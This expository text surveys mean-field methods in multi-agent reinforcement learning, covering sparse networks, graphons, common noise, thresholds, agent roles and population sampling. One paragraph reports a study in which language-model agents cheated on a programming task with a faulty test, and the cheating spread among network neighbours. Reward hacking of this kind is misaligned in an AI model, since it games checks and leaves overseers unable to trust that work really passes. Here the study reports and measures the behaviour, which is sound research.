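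With 20 minor agents, the paper's PPO-based method beat both IPPO and MAPPO on three of five tasks. It did so most clearly at collecting packages, where it scored 1,479 against 804 for MAPPO and 735 for IPPO. IPPO did better at keeping formation around a moving leader, and both IPPO and MAPPO did better at pushing a large object to a target.

In *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023), where the agents are self-interested, the major player affects the minor players like common noise. But this noise depends on the major player's policy, which responds to the minor players.

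Major agents are practical only in small numbers, because each one added multiplies the number of joint states. Ten traffic lights with four phases each have about a million combinations. Treating a city's hundreds of lights as major agents brings back the problem that the population summary was meant to remove, unless each light affects only its own surroundings.

### How many neighbours an average needs

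Many agents are affected only by those near them. A network links each agent to its *neighbours*, and the agent responds to its *local fraction*, the share of its neighbours at A. If every agent tosses a fair coin and the links are random, the local fraction for an agent with d neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.5/√d, so the size of the whole population matters only if it affects d.

| Neighbours of each agent | Number when N = 10,000 | Number when N = 1,000,000 | Standard deviation of the local fraction |
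|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the population | 1,000 | 100,000 | falls from 0.016 to 0.0016 |
| The square root of N | 100 | 1,000 | falls from 0.05 to 0.016 |
| Always four | 4 | 4 | stays at 0.25 |

The network in the first row is *dense*, meaning that each agent's number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. Each agent sees a large random sample of the population, so the global fraction is a good substitute for the local one. The network in the last row is *sparse*, and each agent's sample stays at four however large N becomes.

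A ring is the simplest sparse network. Each agent has two neighbours, so its local fraction is 0, 1/2 or 1 however large N is. If every agent flips a fair coin, these values have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An agent whose reward is 4x(1 − x), where x is now its local fraction, earns 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. The global fraction is almost exactly 0.5 in a large population, so the mean field predicts a reward of 1. In general, an agent with d neighbours has an expected reward of 1 − 1/d, compared with 1 − 1/N in the fully connected population.

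The arrangement of the agents also matters, and the share of agents in each state does not capture it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people on a ring are infected, and each infected person passes the disease to each healthy neighbour with probability 0.2 per step. If infected and healthy people alternate, every healthy person has two infected neighbours, and the expected number of new infections in the next step is 180. If the infected people form one block, only two healthy people are next to it, and the expected number is 0.4.

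Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, therefore call the failure structural rather than technical. The distribution of individual states is no longer enough to predict its own next value, even in the limit of infinitely many agents. Approximate symmetry does not help either. An agent on the ring may have zero or two neighbours at A while the global fraction is 0.5, so α and β do not shrink as the population grows.

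### The Ising model as a check

The Ising model, a physics model for which the exact answer is known, served as a test of MF-Q. Its spins point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. In a large system, most spins point the same way only below a critical temperature.

Mean-field theory replaces each neighbour with the average spin m, which is 1 if all the spins point up and 0 if they balance. A spin with z neighbours then has an average of tanh(zm/T), where T is the temperature in units of the coupling strength between neighbours. For the picture to be consistent, this must equal m:

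m = tanh(zm/T)

When m is small, tanh(zm/T) is close to zm/T. A slight majority therefore grows if T is below z and dies out if T is above z, so the predicted critical temperature is z.

| Network | Neighbours | Mean-field critical temperature | True critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 2 | none: no order at any temperature above zero |
| Square lattice | 4 | 4 | about 2.27 |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | 6 | about 4.51 |

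The error can be large between the two critical temperatures. At T = 3 on the square lattice, mean-field theory predicts that about 89% of the spins point the same way, but in a large system they split evenly. At T = 1, the exact solution and mean-field theory both give more than 99.9% of the spins pointing the same way. The average can therefore be accurate on a sparse network, but it fails where chance differences between small neighbourhoods are strong enough to break up the order.

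When spins are arranged on a line at T = 1, neighbours agree about 88% of the time. But a single disagreement separates the spins on its left from those on its right, so spins ten places apart agree only 53% of the time. Mean-field theory predicts that 98% of the spins point the same way.

MF-Q reproduced the true behaviour of the square lattice because each agent responded to the choices of its own four neighbours. Its transition temperature was about 1.2 instead of 2.27 because its rewards counted each link at half strength. A mean-field method can therefore work on a sparse network if it averages over each agent's own neighbours. A planner who tracks only the global distribution doesn't know what those neighbours are doing.

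### Graphons for dense networks

A dense network can still be uneven. A *graphon* describes the pattern of its links in the limit of infinitely many agents. Every agent receives a label between 0 and 1, and the function W(u, v) gives the strength or probability of a link between agents labelled u and v. If μ_v is the state distribution of agents labelled v, an agent labelled u responds to the weighted population

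∫ W(u, v) μ_v dv

instead of the plain average. A constant W makes all the agents respond to the same distribution.

For example, suppose the couriers belong to two equally large districts, and any two are linked with probability 0.8 if they share a district and 0.2 if they do not. At some moment, 90% of the first district's couriers and 10% of the second's are at A. The global fraction at A is 0.5, but about 74% of a first-district courier's neighbours are there, compared with 26% for a second-district courier. Both percentages become more predictable as the districts grow.

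Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this limit approximates a cooperative team under four main assumptions:

- The network is dense and approaches a fixed graphon as N grows.
- The graphon is Lipschitz, at least piece by piece, so agents with similar labels have similar links.
- Rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the weighted population.
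- Agents with similar labels follow similar policies.

The error then approaches zero, at a rate of 1/√N if the network approaches its graphon at that rate. Each agent uses a final policy that depends on its label and takes only the agent's own state as input, so execution is decentralised once every agent has its label.

To make learning practical, Hu and colleagues divide the labels into blocks and give every agent in a block the same policy. Each block is then a class, and each pair of classes has its own strength of interaction. More blocks describe the network in finer detail but leave fewer agents in each. In their experiments, the team's reward moved closer to the block model's prediction as N grew, and the method performed about as well as popular multi-agent algorithms.

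Whether a network is dense can depend on how the system grows. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe warehouse robots that interact within a fixed radius. Doubling the number of robots on the same floor doubles the number of neighbours each robot has, so the network is dense and a graphon is a suitable model. If the warehouse doubles in size along with the fleet, each robot has about as many neighbours as before, and the network becomes sparse.

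A graphon cannot represent that second case. If each of N agents has four neighbours on average, the probability of a link between two random agents is about 4/N. As N grows, this probability and the graphon both approach zero, which would wrongly imply that the agents have no influence on one another.

### Sparse networks and local limits

Researchers have extended graphons towards sparser networks in stages. *Lp graphons* remove the upper limit on W to allow very well-connected agents. *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (2024) brings another generalisation, *graphexes*, into mean field games. Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025) point out in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* that both generalisations still require the average number of neighbours to grow without limit. This average may grow more slowly than N, as in the square-root row of the earlier table, but it can't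 stay fixed at a number such as four. Work on such limits continues, for instance in *Graphexon Mean Field Games on Large Network Limits* (2026).

The requirement excludes many real networks. The internet and networks of scientific co-authors roughly follow a *power law*, in which the share of agents with d neighbours is proportional to d^(−c), with c between 2 and 3. For c = 2.5, the average agent has about two neighbours, but three quarters of the agents have only one, so their local fraction is always 0 or 1.

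Fabian and colleagues use a different limit, called *local weak convergence*. It requires that the probability distribution of a randomly chosen agent's surroundings, within a fixed number of links, converges as N grows. A large ring satisfies this trivially because every agent's surroundings look the same. The average number of neighbours can stay finite as N grows.

Their model has a separate mean field for each number of neighbours, and agents with the same number share a policy. They prove that under any fixed policies, the share of each group's agents in each state converges as the team grows. If the reward is continuous, the team's reward converges too. Their guarantee for optimal policies is weaker. If the planner chooses from a finite list of policies, the best one in the limit is also the best for every sufficiently large team.

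The exact limit takes a lot of computation, because what happens to an agent at step t may depend on everyone within t links, and the number of possible neighbourhoods can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. Ignoring the few well-connected agents does not solve this, because they account for too many of the links. With c = 2.5, about 96% of agents have at most five neighbours, but the remaining 4% account for about a third of all link ends.

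Fabian and colleagues therefore approximate the limit with two systems. Agents with few neighbours keep their separate mean fields, and all agents with more neighbours than a chosen threshold share one. The approximation assumes that an agent's neighbours are drawn at random, with each agent's chance of being drawn proportional to its number of links. This assumption suits some random networks but ignores any tendency of similar agents to link to each other. In tests on synthetic and real networks, the method outperformed versions based on Lp graphons and graphexes in many cases but not all.

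Schmidt and Cui give a fuller theory in which the planner tracks a distribution of *neighbourhoods* instead of a distribution of states. Each neighbourhood consists of an agent, those around it, their links and their states. On the ring of 1,000 people, this summary distinguishes the alternating pattern from the single block. In a fully connected population, it reduces to the ordinary mean field.

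Their main result bounds how large the neighbourhoods must be. If an agent affects only its direct neighbours at each step and h steps remain, the best policy depends only on the agents within h links, because effects from farther away cannot arrive in time. They also prove that the finite team's best achievable reward converges to that of the limit, provided the network converges locally, the set of policies is compact and the rewards respond continuously to the policy. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how many agents are enough.

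Even within a neighbourhood, the possible patterns of states soon become too numerous to list as the radius grows. With two states per agent, a ring has eight possible patterns within one link of an agent and about two million within ten. On a square grid, the 61 agents within five links have about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ patterns, counting rotations and mirror images separately.

Schmidt and Cui therefore use *graph neural networks*, in which each agent repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours. The output does not depend on the order of the neighbours. Each round extends an agent's view by one link, so an agent that uses five rounds at execution needs information from up to five links away, which its neighbours have to pass along.

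### Ignoring distant agents

Discounting allows a similar shortcut for tasks without a final step. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, its next state also depends on its direct neighbours, and each policy uses only the agent's own state. Someone m links away then cannot affect the agent's reward for m steps, and by then the discount factor has reduced that reward to γᵐ of its value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everyone more than m links away changes the agent's value by at most

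γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ)

To keep this below 1% of the largest possible value, an agent has to consider the following numbers of agents, including itself:

| γ | Links to keep | Agents on a ring | Agents on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |

None of these numbers depends on N, but at γ = 0.9 the grid already needs a large neighbourhood. The bound allows an influence to arrive at full strength after any number of links. If influence weakens at every link, far fewer agents are enough.

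Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li used this exponential decay to build an actor-critic method. Each agent's critic takes only the states and actions of nearby agents as input, so its size depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the population. The agents may all be different, because the method never averages them. The method assumes a fixed network, interactions between neighbours only, and neighbourhoods that stay small.

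The first of these assumptions fails for cars and couriers because their neighbours change as they move. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Decentralized Network Approach* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) puts the network on the states instead, such as the zones of a city. An agent can move only to an adjacent zone, and its reward and transitions depend on how many agents are in its own zone and the adjacent ones. Its policy uses only its current zone and the share of agents there.

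Gu and colleagues treat the agents in each zone as a team and write the joint value as a sum of team values. A zone's influence on a team's value decays exponentially with distance, so each team's critic can leave out distant zones. In a city divided into a grid of 100 zones, a critic that covers a zone and its four neighbours needs population counts for five zones instead of 100. Gu and colleagues call this *localised training with decentralised execution* because training, like execution, needs no central record of the whole city.

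Because the method combines truncation with counting, it still assumes that the agents are exchangeable, which the method of Qu, Wierman and Li does not. Two couriers in the same zone must face the same rewards and transition probabilities. If they differ, the state must also include their classes, which multiplies the number of counts again.

Truncation works worst on dense networks, where graphons work best. Anand and colleagues note that it becomes intractable as networks grow denser. If each of 10,000 agents has 1,000 random neighbours, almost every agent is within two links of every other, so there are very few distant agents to leave out. A few long-distance links can have a similar effect in an otherwise sparse network, because they shorten the paths between agents who would be far apart on a grid.

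### Cheating among language-model agents

Local contact can also matter when agents are not learning from rewards. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed language-model agents in 12 networks of 256 and gave them a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. At any given moment, the overall share of cheaters is the same for everyone in a network, so that share alone could not distinguish the two groups. However, the comparison pools several rounds, during which cheating became more common, so contact may not explain the whole gap. On a second problem, nobody cheated. The study is evidence that an agent's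 immediate contacts can matter more than the population average, but it does not test mean-field learning, because the models' weights were fixed and no agent learned a value function.

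## Shared shocks, thresholds and divided roles

The mean field can also fail when the agents are identical and all respond to the whole population. The error bounds assume that random events affect each agent independently and that a small change in the population has a small effect. If either assumption fails, adding more agents may not reduce the error.

### Shocks that reach everyone

*Common noise* is a random shock that affects all agents at once. Suppose couriers are split evenly between depots A and B, and each morning a storm hits one depot, chosen with equal probability, and drives half of its couriers to the other. Depot A then has either 25% or 75% of the couriers, whether there are 100 of them or a million. The average is still 50%, so a planner who looked only at the average would see no imbalance to correct.

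Suppose the couriers can then switch depots before the day's reward, which is 4x(1 − x) minus half the share of couriers who switch. The table gives a large team's long-run average reward.

| What couriers know | Rule | Average daily reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own depot | Stay | 0.67 |
| Only their own depot | Switch with probability 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Where the storm hit | Leave the fuller depot with probability 1/3 | 0.875 |

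The second rule uses the best fixed probability for switching. It removes part of the imbalance, but the probability doesn't depend on the direction of the imbalance, so some couriers switch the wrong way. The third rule restores an even split every day, whether couriers observe the storm or x.

A single timetable is no longer enough, because the population's path depends on the storms. Under the first rule, 20 days of storms can produce more than a million different paths. Mean field games have the same difficulty, so *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) defines a separate population path for each sequence of shocks.

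The planner therefore works with the *conditional mean field*, the distribution of the agents' states given all the shared shocks so far. If z is the next shock, the distribution moves to Φ(μ, π, z), and the Bellman equation becomes

V(μ) = max over π of [ r(μ, π) + γ E V(Φ(μ, π, z)) ]

The expectation E is only over the shared shock, because the agents' individual randomness averages out. Carmona and Laurière's earlier convergence result still holds, so the empirical distribution approaches the conditional mean field for almost every sequence of shocks. In their computer network example, the shock is the intensity of attacks, which changes every machine's risk of infection.

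The planner can also create common noise. If it picks rules at random during training, each draw sets the rule for every agent, so the randomness does not average out across agents. The conditional mean field then depends on the planner's past draws as well as on the external shocks.

*Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (2025) studies a planner who sends the same instruction to every agent. With finitely many agents, the instruction may depend on each agent's individual shocks, but in the limit it depends only on the shared ones. The paper proves that the finite problem converges to the limit, so in a large population this planner loses very little by ignoring individual shocks. In continuous time the conditional distribution is a random process, and *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026) describes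 the technical difficulties this creates for learning.

Common noise also limits how much a planner can learn from a large simulation. Ten thousand couriers simulated for one week still experience only seven storms. To learn how storms affect the reward, the planner needs to simulate more weeks, since adding couriers helps little.

### Modelling the shared part exactly

*Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States* takes the mean-field limit only for the agents and tracks their shared environment exactly. In its main example, N schedulers send jobs to two queues, each with room for five. Some schedulers can reach both queues and others only one, but all see both queue lengths. On average, about 2.5 jobs arrive per step regardless of N, so the queue lengths stay random even as N grows.

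The model redraws each scheduler's access to the queues at every step from a fixed distribution. The planner therefore needs only the two queue lengths, which have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. For each combination it chooses one probability, because only schedulers with access to both queues have a real choice. Execution is decentralised because the schedulers observe the queues themselves. The paper describes redrawing the agents' states as a strong assumption. If those states persisted, the planner would have to track their distribution too.

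A job is lost if it arrives at a full queue. The approximation still holds despite this abrupt change, because the planner has the exact queue lengths. The theory requires only that the reward and the *probabilities* of the next queue lengths change continuously with the schedulers' choices.

In simulations, the trained rule's reward approached the value predicted by the mean-field limit as N grew. The trained rule performed about as well as joining the shortest accessible queue, so the experiment supports the approximation but doesn't show that this task needs a learned rule.

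### Thresholds

The result is different if the abrupt change depends on the population itself. Cui and colleagues give a counterexample in which agents start at A or B with equal probability, and the dynamics, observations or rewards jump when the population is evenly split. The mean field stays exactly at the boundary, while a finite population falls on one side or the other by chance.

Suppose the road to A jams if more than half of the couriers use it, and each courier tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take it. The mean field puts exactly half of them on the road, so it predicts that the road never jams. But the road jams on 46% of days with 100 couriers and on 49.6% of days with 10,000. The prediction gets worse as the number of couriers grows, even though the fraction on the road gets closer to 0.5. If a jam also affects where couriers go next, later steps may enlarge the error.

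A planner may steer the population towards such a boundary. Suppose the team's reward is 1 if more than half of the couriers are at A and 0 otherwise, minus half the fraction at A. A planner that optimises for the limit will keep that fraction as little above 0.5 as possible.

| Each courier's probability of choosing A | Reward in the limit | With 100 couriers | With 10,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
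| 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If each courier acts with probability 0.51, a team of 100 misses its majority almost half the time. The best probability is about 0.62 for that team and about 0.516 for a team of 10,000. The mean-field limit gives no reason to keep any safety margin above one half.

Randomness in the threshold can remove the problem. Suppose the road's capacity varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60% of the couriers. For x between those values, the probability of a jam is 5(x − 0.4), which is continuous. At an even split, the mean field now correctly predicts a jam on half of days.

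### When a single agent decides the outcome

Some rewards depend on the worst-performing agent. Suppose couriers' delays are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, and the team can't start until the last courier arrives. The average wait is 5.2 minutes with 100 couriers and 9.8 minutes with 10,000, although the mean field is the same. Each courier has a weight of only 1/N in the distribution, but a single late courier can delay the whole team by any amount.

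The team could instead start when 95% of the couriers have arrived. The wait is then about three minutes for any large N, and a planner can predict it from the mean field. But this changes the objective, and it doesn't work if the last courier is carrying something the team needs to start, such as the keys.

A single agent's action can matter just as much. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a game in which two agents each choose whether to repair a component. Backup components change how the agents should coordinate, because one repair may be enough.

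Suppose exactly one of N identical agents should make a repair. If they all follow the same rule and share no signal, their best strategy is for each to volunteer with probability 1/N. They then succeed half the time with two agents and 37% of the time with 100. As N goes to infinity, the share of agents making a repair goes to zero whether one agent volunteers or none does, so the distribution of actions doesn't show whether the team succeeded.

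### Gathering and spreading out

Cui and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which all the agents should gather in one place. Suppose the team earns (2x − 1)², where x is the share of couriers at depot A. The reward is 1 if all the couriers are at the same depot and 0 if they split evenly. If a planner tosses one coin and sends everyone to A or B depending on the result, each courier goes to A half the time and the reward is always 1. If 100 couriers each toss their own coin, each still goes to A half the time, but the expected reward is only 0.01.

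The failure occurs even though the reward is continuous and the couriers are exchangeable. It comes from replacing one shared coin toss with 100 separate ones, which is why Cui and colleagues need a deterministic upper-level policy.

The team also earns 1 if everyone always gathers at A, so it doesn't need randomness unless someone can exploit a predictable choice. Suppose a thief who knows the couriers' rule waits at one depot, and the team earns 1 only if everyone gathers at the other. If the couriers always choose A, the thief waits there and the team earns nothing. If they all carry the same secret list of random depots, loaded before departure, the team earns 0.5 on average. If each courier tosses a separate coin, the team earns almost nothing, because the couriers almost never all choose the same depot.

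Couriers who start at the same place, follow the same rule and read the same list all go to the same depot. To spread out, they need different instructions or coin tosses that are private rather than shared.

| Task for 100 couriers | Private coin tosses | Shared random list | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather at an unpredictable depot | Fail | Work | Fail |
| Split roughly evenly | Work | Fail | Work |
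| Split exactly evenly | Usually fail | Fail | Work |

### One policy and three rewards

How much a team loses without assigned roles depends on the reward. Suppose 100 couriers share one policy and have neither an index nor a shared signal. For each of the following rewards, their best policy is to choose a depot by tossing a fair coin, whereas couriers with assigned depots could always earn 1.

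| Reward | Expected value with 100 couriers | With 10,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if couriers 1–50 all choose one depot and couriers 51–100 all choose the other | 2/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1 if exactly half of the couriers are at A | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 1 − \|2x − 1\|, which falls steadily with the imbalance | 0.92 | 0.992 |

(With 10,000 couriers, the halves in the first row have 5,000 members each.)

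The first reward is an example from Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If every agent chooses A with probability θ, the two successful joint actions have a total probability of

2 θ^(N/2) (1 − θ)^(N/2)

This is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ᴺ. A shared random list would not help, because it gives couriers in both halves the same instruction.

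The second reward is *anonymous*, meaning it depends on how many couriers go to each depot but not on which ones. About 10²⁹ joint actions now succeed instead of two. The chance of success still falls as N grows, because a single misplaced courier loses the whole reward. The third reward is both anonymous and continuous. A few misplaced couriers reduce it only slightly, and the shared policy approaches the best possible result as the team grows.

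*Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States* proves a general version of this result. If any N policies act independently given the environment's state, replacing each with their average does not change the expected distribution over states and actions. With S agent states and k actions, the typical distance between the realised distributions before and after the replacement is at most Sk/√N at each step, for a given state of the environment. If the rewards and the environment's transitions are continuous, the difference in total reward therefore vanishes as N grows.

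For example, if 50 couriers always choose A and 50 always choose B, their average policy is a fair coin toss between A and B. The theorem does not cover the planner who tosses one coin for everyone, because that links the couriers' choices.

In small teams, roles can matter even when the reward is continuous. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) shows that whether they do depends on how the reward combines the agents' contributions. Suppose two agents each have an hour to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the larger of the two agents' contributions to it, in hours, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. The team earns 1 if each agent specialises in a different task, but only 0.5 if both divide their time equally.

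If the rule is reversed, so that a task's score is the smaller contribution and the team earns the higher score, both agents should work on the same task, and identical policies are enough. Even under the first rule, a large team can often manage without assigned roles. If ten agents each spend their hour on a task chosen at random, the chance that both tasks are covered is 99.8%.

### Giving agents different roles

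Adding an index to a shared network's input lets agents take different roles, but one bit per courier is enough for the first two rewards in the table. Giving half of the couriers a 0 and the rest a 1 lets the shared policy send each group to a different depot. This assignment guarantees an exact split, which private coin tosses do not.

A full index is more general. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tests it in a game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends. One has to step aside for the other, so they get stuck if they behave identically. The best possible reward is −0.48.

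| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Shared policy without an index | −0.64 |
| Shared policy with an index | −0.48 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

An index also improved the shared policy on nine of ten StarCraft maps, raising the win rate from 35% to 89% on a map where five units fight six. As in the earlier tests of MAPPO, separate networks did much worse than shared ones on some maps. But these teams are small, and in the earlier taxi game the shared network learned faster without an index.

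Sometimes a team should be able to use many different assignments of agents to actions. In Fu and colleagues' *permutation game*, N agents choose among N actions and succeed only if every action is chosen exactly once. If the agents share a policy that isn't given each agent's index, they succeed at most 9.4% of the time with four agents and 0.04% of the time with ten. Agents with separate policies can learn one successful assignment, but they can't vary it unless they share a signal.

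Fu and colleagues instead let the agents choose in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices. With four agents, the trained policy used all 24 successful assignments. But each agent has to communicate its action before the next can choose, so a team of 1,000 would need a long chain of messages at each step. A shared random list could select an assignment without these messages if each agent also knew its index.

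Separate policies also create a training problem, because updates that would each help alone can conflict. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, the reward is the product of two agents' actions, which average −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. If each update can change an average by up to 1 and both agents make the largest change that looks beneficial, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1, its average becomes 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

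Their algorithms therefore update the agents one after another, which avoids the conflict without requiring shared parameters. The idealised version never lowers the team's expected reward. With thousands of agents, though, each round of training requires thousands of successive policy updates.

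## Estimating the population from a sample and learning what to summarise

A method that reacts to the population must represent it as a list of numbers. The most direct choice is a histogram, which gives the share of agents in each state. Methods that store values in a table also need a finite set of histograms, usually all those whose shares are multiples of 1/M for some whole number M. With S states, there are C(M + S − 1, S − 1) such histograms, by the earlier counting formula.

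| States | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 20 million | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

A coarse step is of little use when there are many states. If agents spread evenly over 20 states, each state's share is 0.05. With a step of 0.1, the nearest grid points put 0.1 in ten of the states and nothing in the rest. Each of these points is at distance 1 from the true distribution, half the maximum of 2.

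A neural network needs no table, because it can take the S shares directly as inputs. But continuous positions are still a problem, because dividing each of six dimensions into ten intervals gives a million cells, and 200 agents leave nearly all of them empty.

The *kernels* mentioned earlier replace the cells with a modest number of reference points b₁, b₂, and so on. Each point gets a value that is high when many agents are near it, for example

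φⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−|sᵢ − bⱼ|² / 2σ²)

where sᵢ is agent i's position and σ sets how far each point's influence reaches. Suppose all the couriers on a road move from kilometre 9.9 to kilometre 10.1. A histogram with two cells that meet at kilometre 10 jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With reference points at kilometres 5 and 15 and σ = 5, the kernel values only change from (0.62, 0.59) to (0.59, 0.62).

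Each kernel value is an average over the agents. If the agents are independent, its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√N in any number of dimensions. But different crowds can produce the same values if there are too few reference points. Cui and colleagues also used kernels for the local rule that the planner gives the agents. A neural network rule failed in their experiments because the planner had to choose all the network's weights at every step.

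### Learning for k agents and acting on a sample

Histograms and kernel values both require the state of every agent. Anand and Qu (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, use a random sample instead. They study a *global agent*, such as the operator of a power grid, whose actions affect many local agents that make no decisions themselves. One inspiration was a known trick from queueing, where a dispatcher checks two random queues before deciding where to send a job. Their method has three steps:

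1. Choose a sample size k, and treat the system as if it had only k local agents. Average their rewards, so that the scale stays the same.
2. Use a simulator to learn the value of each global action, given the global agent's state and the histogram of the k local states.
3. At execution, draw k of the N local agents afresh at every step, observe their states, and take the action with the highest value for that histogram.

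For each global state and action, a table that lists the k sampled states in order needs Sᵏ entries. The mean-field form, which only counts the agents in each state, needs a number of order k^S. With five local states, the sizes are as follows:

| Agents in the table | Ordered lists, 5ᵏ | The estimate k⁵ | Exact number of histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 100,000 | 1,001 |
| 50 | 9 × 10³⁴ | 313 million | 316,251 |
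| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁶⁹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 42 billion |

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) extends the method to local agents that also act. Each local agent samples k − 1 others, looks up the best joint action for this small group and carries out its own part. The histogram now counts state-action pairs, so the number of possible histograms is of order k^(S × number of actions).

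Their algorithm uses ordered lists when these formulas give a smaller table for lists than for histograms, which happens when there are many states and few sampled agents. With 100 states, one action and k = 3, there are a million lists, while k^S is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But k^S greatly overestimates the number of histograms here, which is only 171,700. There can never be more histograms than lists, because each list has exactly one histogram.

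If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) × √( ℓ (N − k + 1) / (2Nk) ) + 4/√k

with high probability. Here ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with k and the number of states and actions. The error is therefore of order 1/√k, apart from logarithms, and hardly depends on N. A sample of 50 gives almost the same guarantee for a thousand agents as for a million.

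But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9, five local states, three local actions, five global actions and k = 50 out of 1,000 agents, it is about 51, although no policy can earn more than 10. Reducing it to 1 would take a sample of about 290,000 agents from a much larger population. Anand and colleagues suggest letting k grow like log N, which makes learning exponentially faster than with the full histogram. With that choice, going from a thousand agents to a million doubles k, which divides the error by only about 1.4.

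The model also leaves out direct interaction between local agents, which is much of what makes populations difficult. A local agent's reward and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The model therefore can't represent a courier's delay at a crowded depot unless the global state records the crowding, but the global agent's next state depends only on that agent's current state and action.

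The experiments used eight agents on a 6 × 6 grid, and eight or 50 agents in a variant of Gaussian Squeeze. Rewards rose as k approached N, and on the grid even small samples came close to the full method. But the Gaussian Squeeze variant sets the global state to the rounded-up average of the local states, which breaks the rule that local agents cannot change the global state directly.

### Who draws the sample

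Sampling can require more communication than counting every agent. With 1,000 local agents and k = 50, the global agent needs 50 reports per step, but the local agents need 49 each, or 49,000 in total. A central counter would need only 1,000 reports and one broadcast.

The agents could all use one shared sample, but then its error would affect them all, like common noise. Suppose 80% of 10,000 couriers are at depot A, and each courier there leaves with probability 1 − 0.5/x̂, where x̂ is the share at A in a sample of 50 couriers. If all the couriers use the same sample, the next share at A has a standard deviation of about 0.035 around a mean close to 0.5. If each draws its own sample, the errors nearly average out, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.004 around a mean of 0.5025.

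Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, leave the sampling to the global agent. It sees k local states at each step, while each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. Training alternates between the two kinds of agent:

1. Hold the local agents' shared rule fixed, and learn the global agent's best response with the sampling method.
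2. Hold the global agent's rule fixed, and learn a better shared rule for the local agents.
3. Keep a new rule only if it raises the estimated team reward by more than a set tolerance, and stop when the estimate changes by less than that.

The global agent reacts to k agents that a single local agent can't see, so the second step of training simulates k local agents together and updates them one after another within each time step.

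The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such an equilibrium can be much worse than the team's optimum. For example, a dispatcher and its robots may settle on one zone even though another would be better for both.

The alternating method also removes the number of local actions from the exponent. With five zones and three actions, this makes little difference, because the number of training samples grows like k^14.5 and the table in the 2024 method grows like k^15. With ten actions, the first exponent stays at 14.5 and the second rises to 50.

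In the main experiment, a dispatcher chose which of five warehouse zones should get priority, and 1,000 robots earned most when they were there. Rewards generally rose with the number of robots sampled, k, as did computing time. With 35 sampled robots, the dispatcher chose the most crowded zone more than twice as often as with one.

The theorem does not explain this success. For this task at k = 50, its constants give a tolerance of about 22,000, but the total discounted reward cannot exceed 290. Training with that tolerance would stop at the first comparison and return the initial random rules. Anand and Karmarkar say that their simulations test the predicted trade-off between reward and computing time, not the theory's conservative constants.

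A second experiment placed 500 robots on a line in two clusters, initially split 55 to 45, and trained the dispatcher to identify the most crowded part of the line. At that split, a single sampled robot gives the right answer 55% of the time. A majority vote is right about 73% of the time with 35 sampled robots and about 83% with 75. In a very large population, being right 99% of the time would take a sample of more than 500. The sample size needed depends on how close the decision is, so k = 50 can be plenty for one choice and too few for another.

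The graphon method of Anand and colleagues needs no global agent and lets each agent respond to its neighbours. Each agent draws its sample at random, with probabilities proportional to the strength of its links. In the earlier example of two districts, a courier would draw 80% of its sample from its own district. The share at A in the sample would then average 74%, the correct share among that courier's neighbours, whereas uniform sampling would give 50%.

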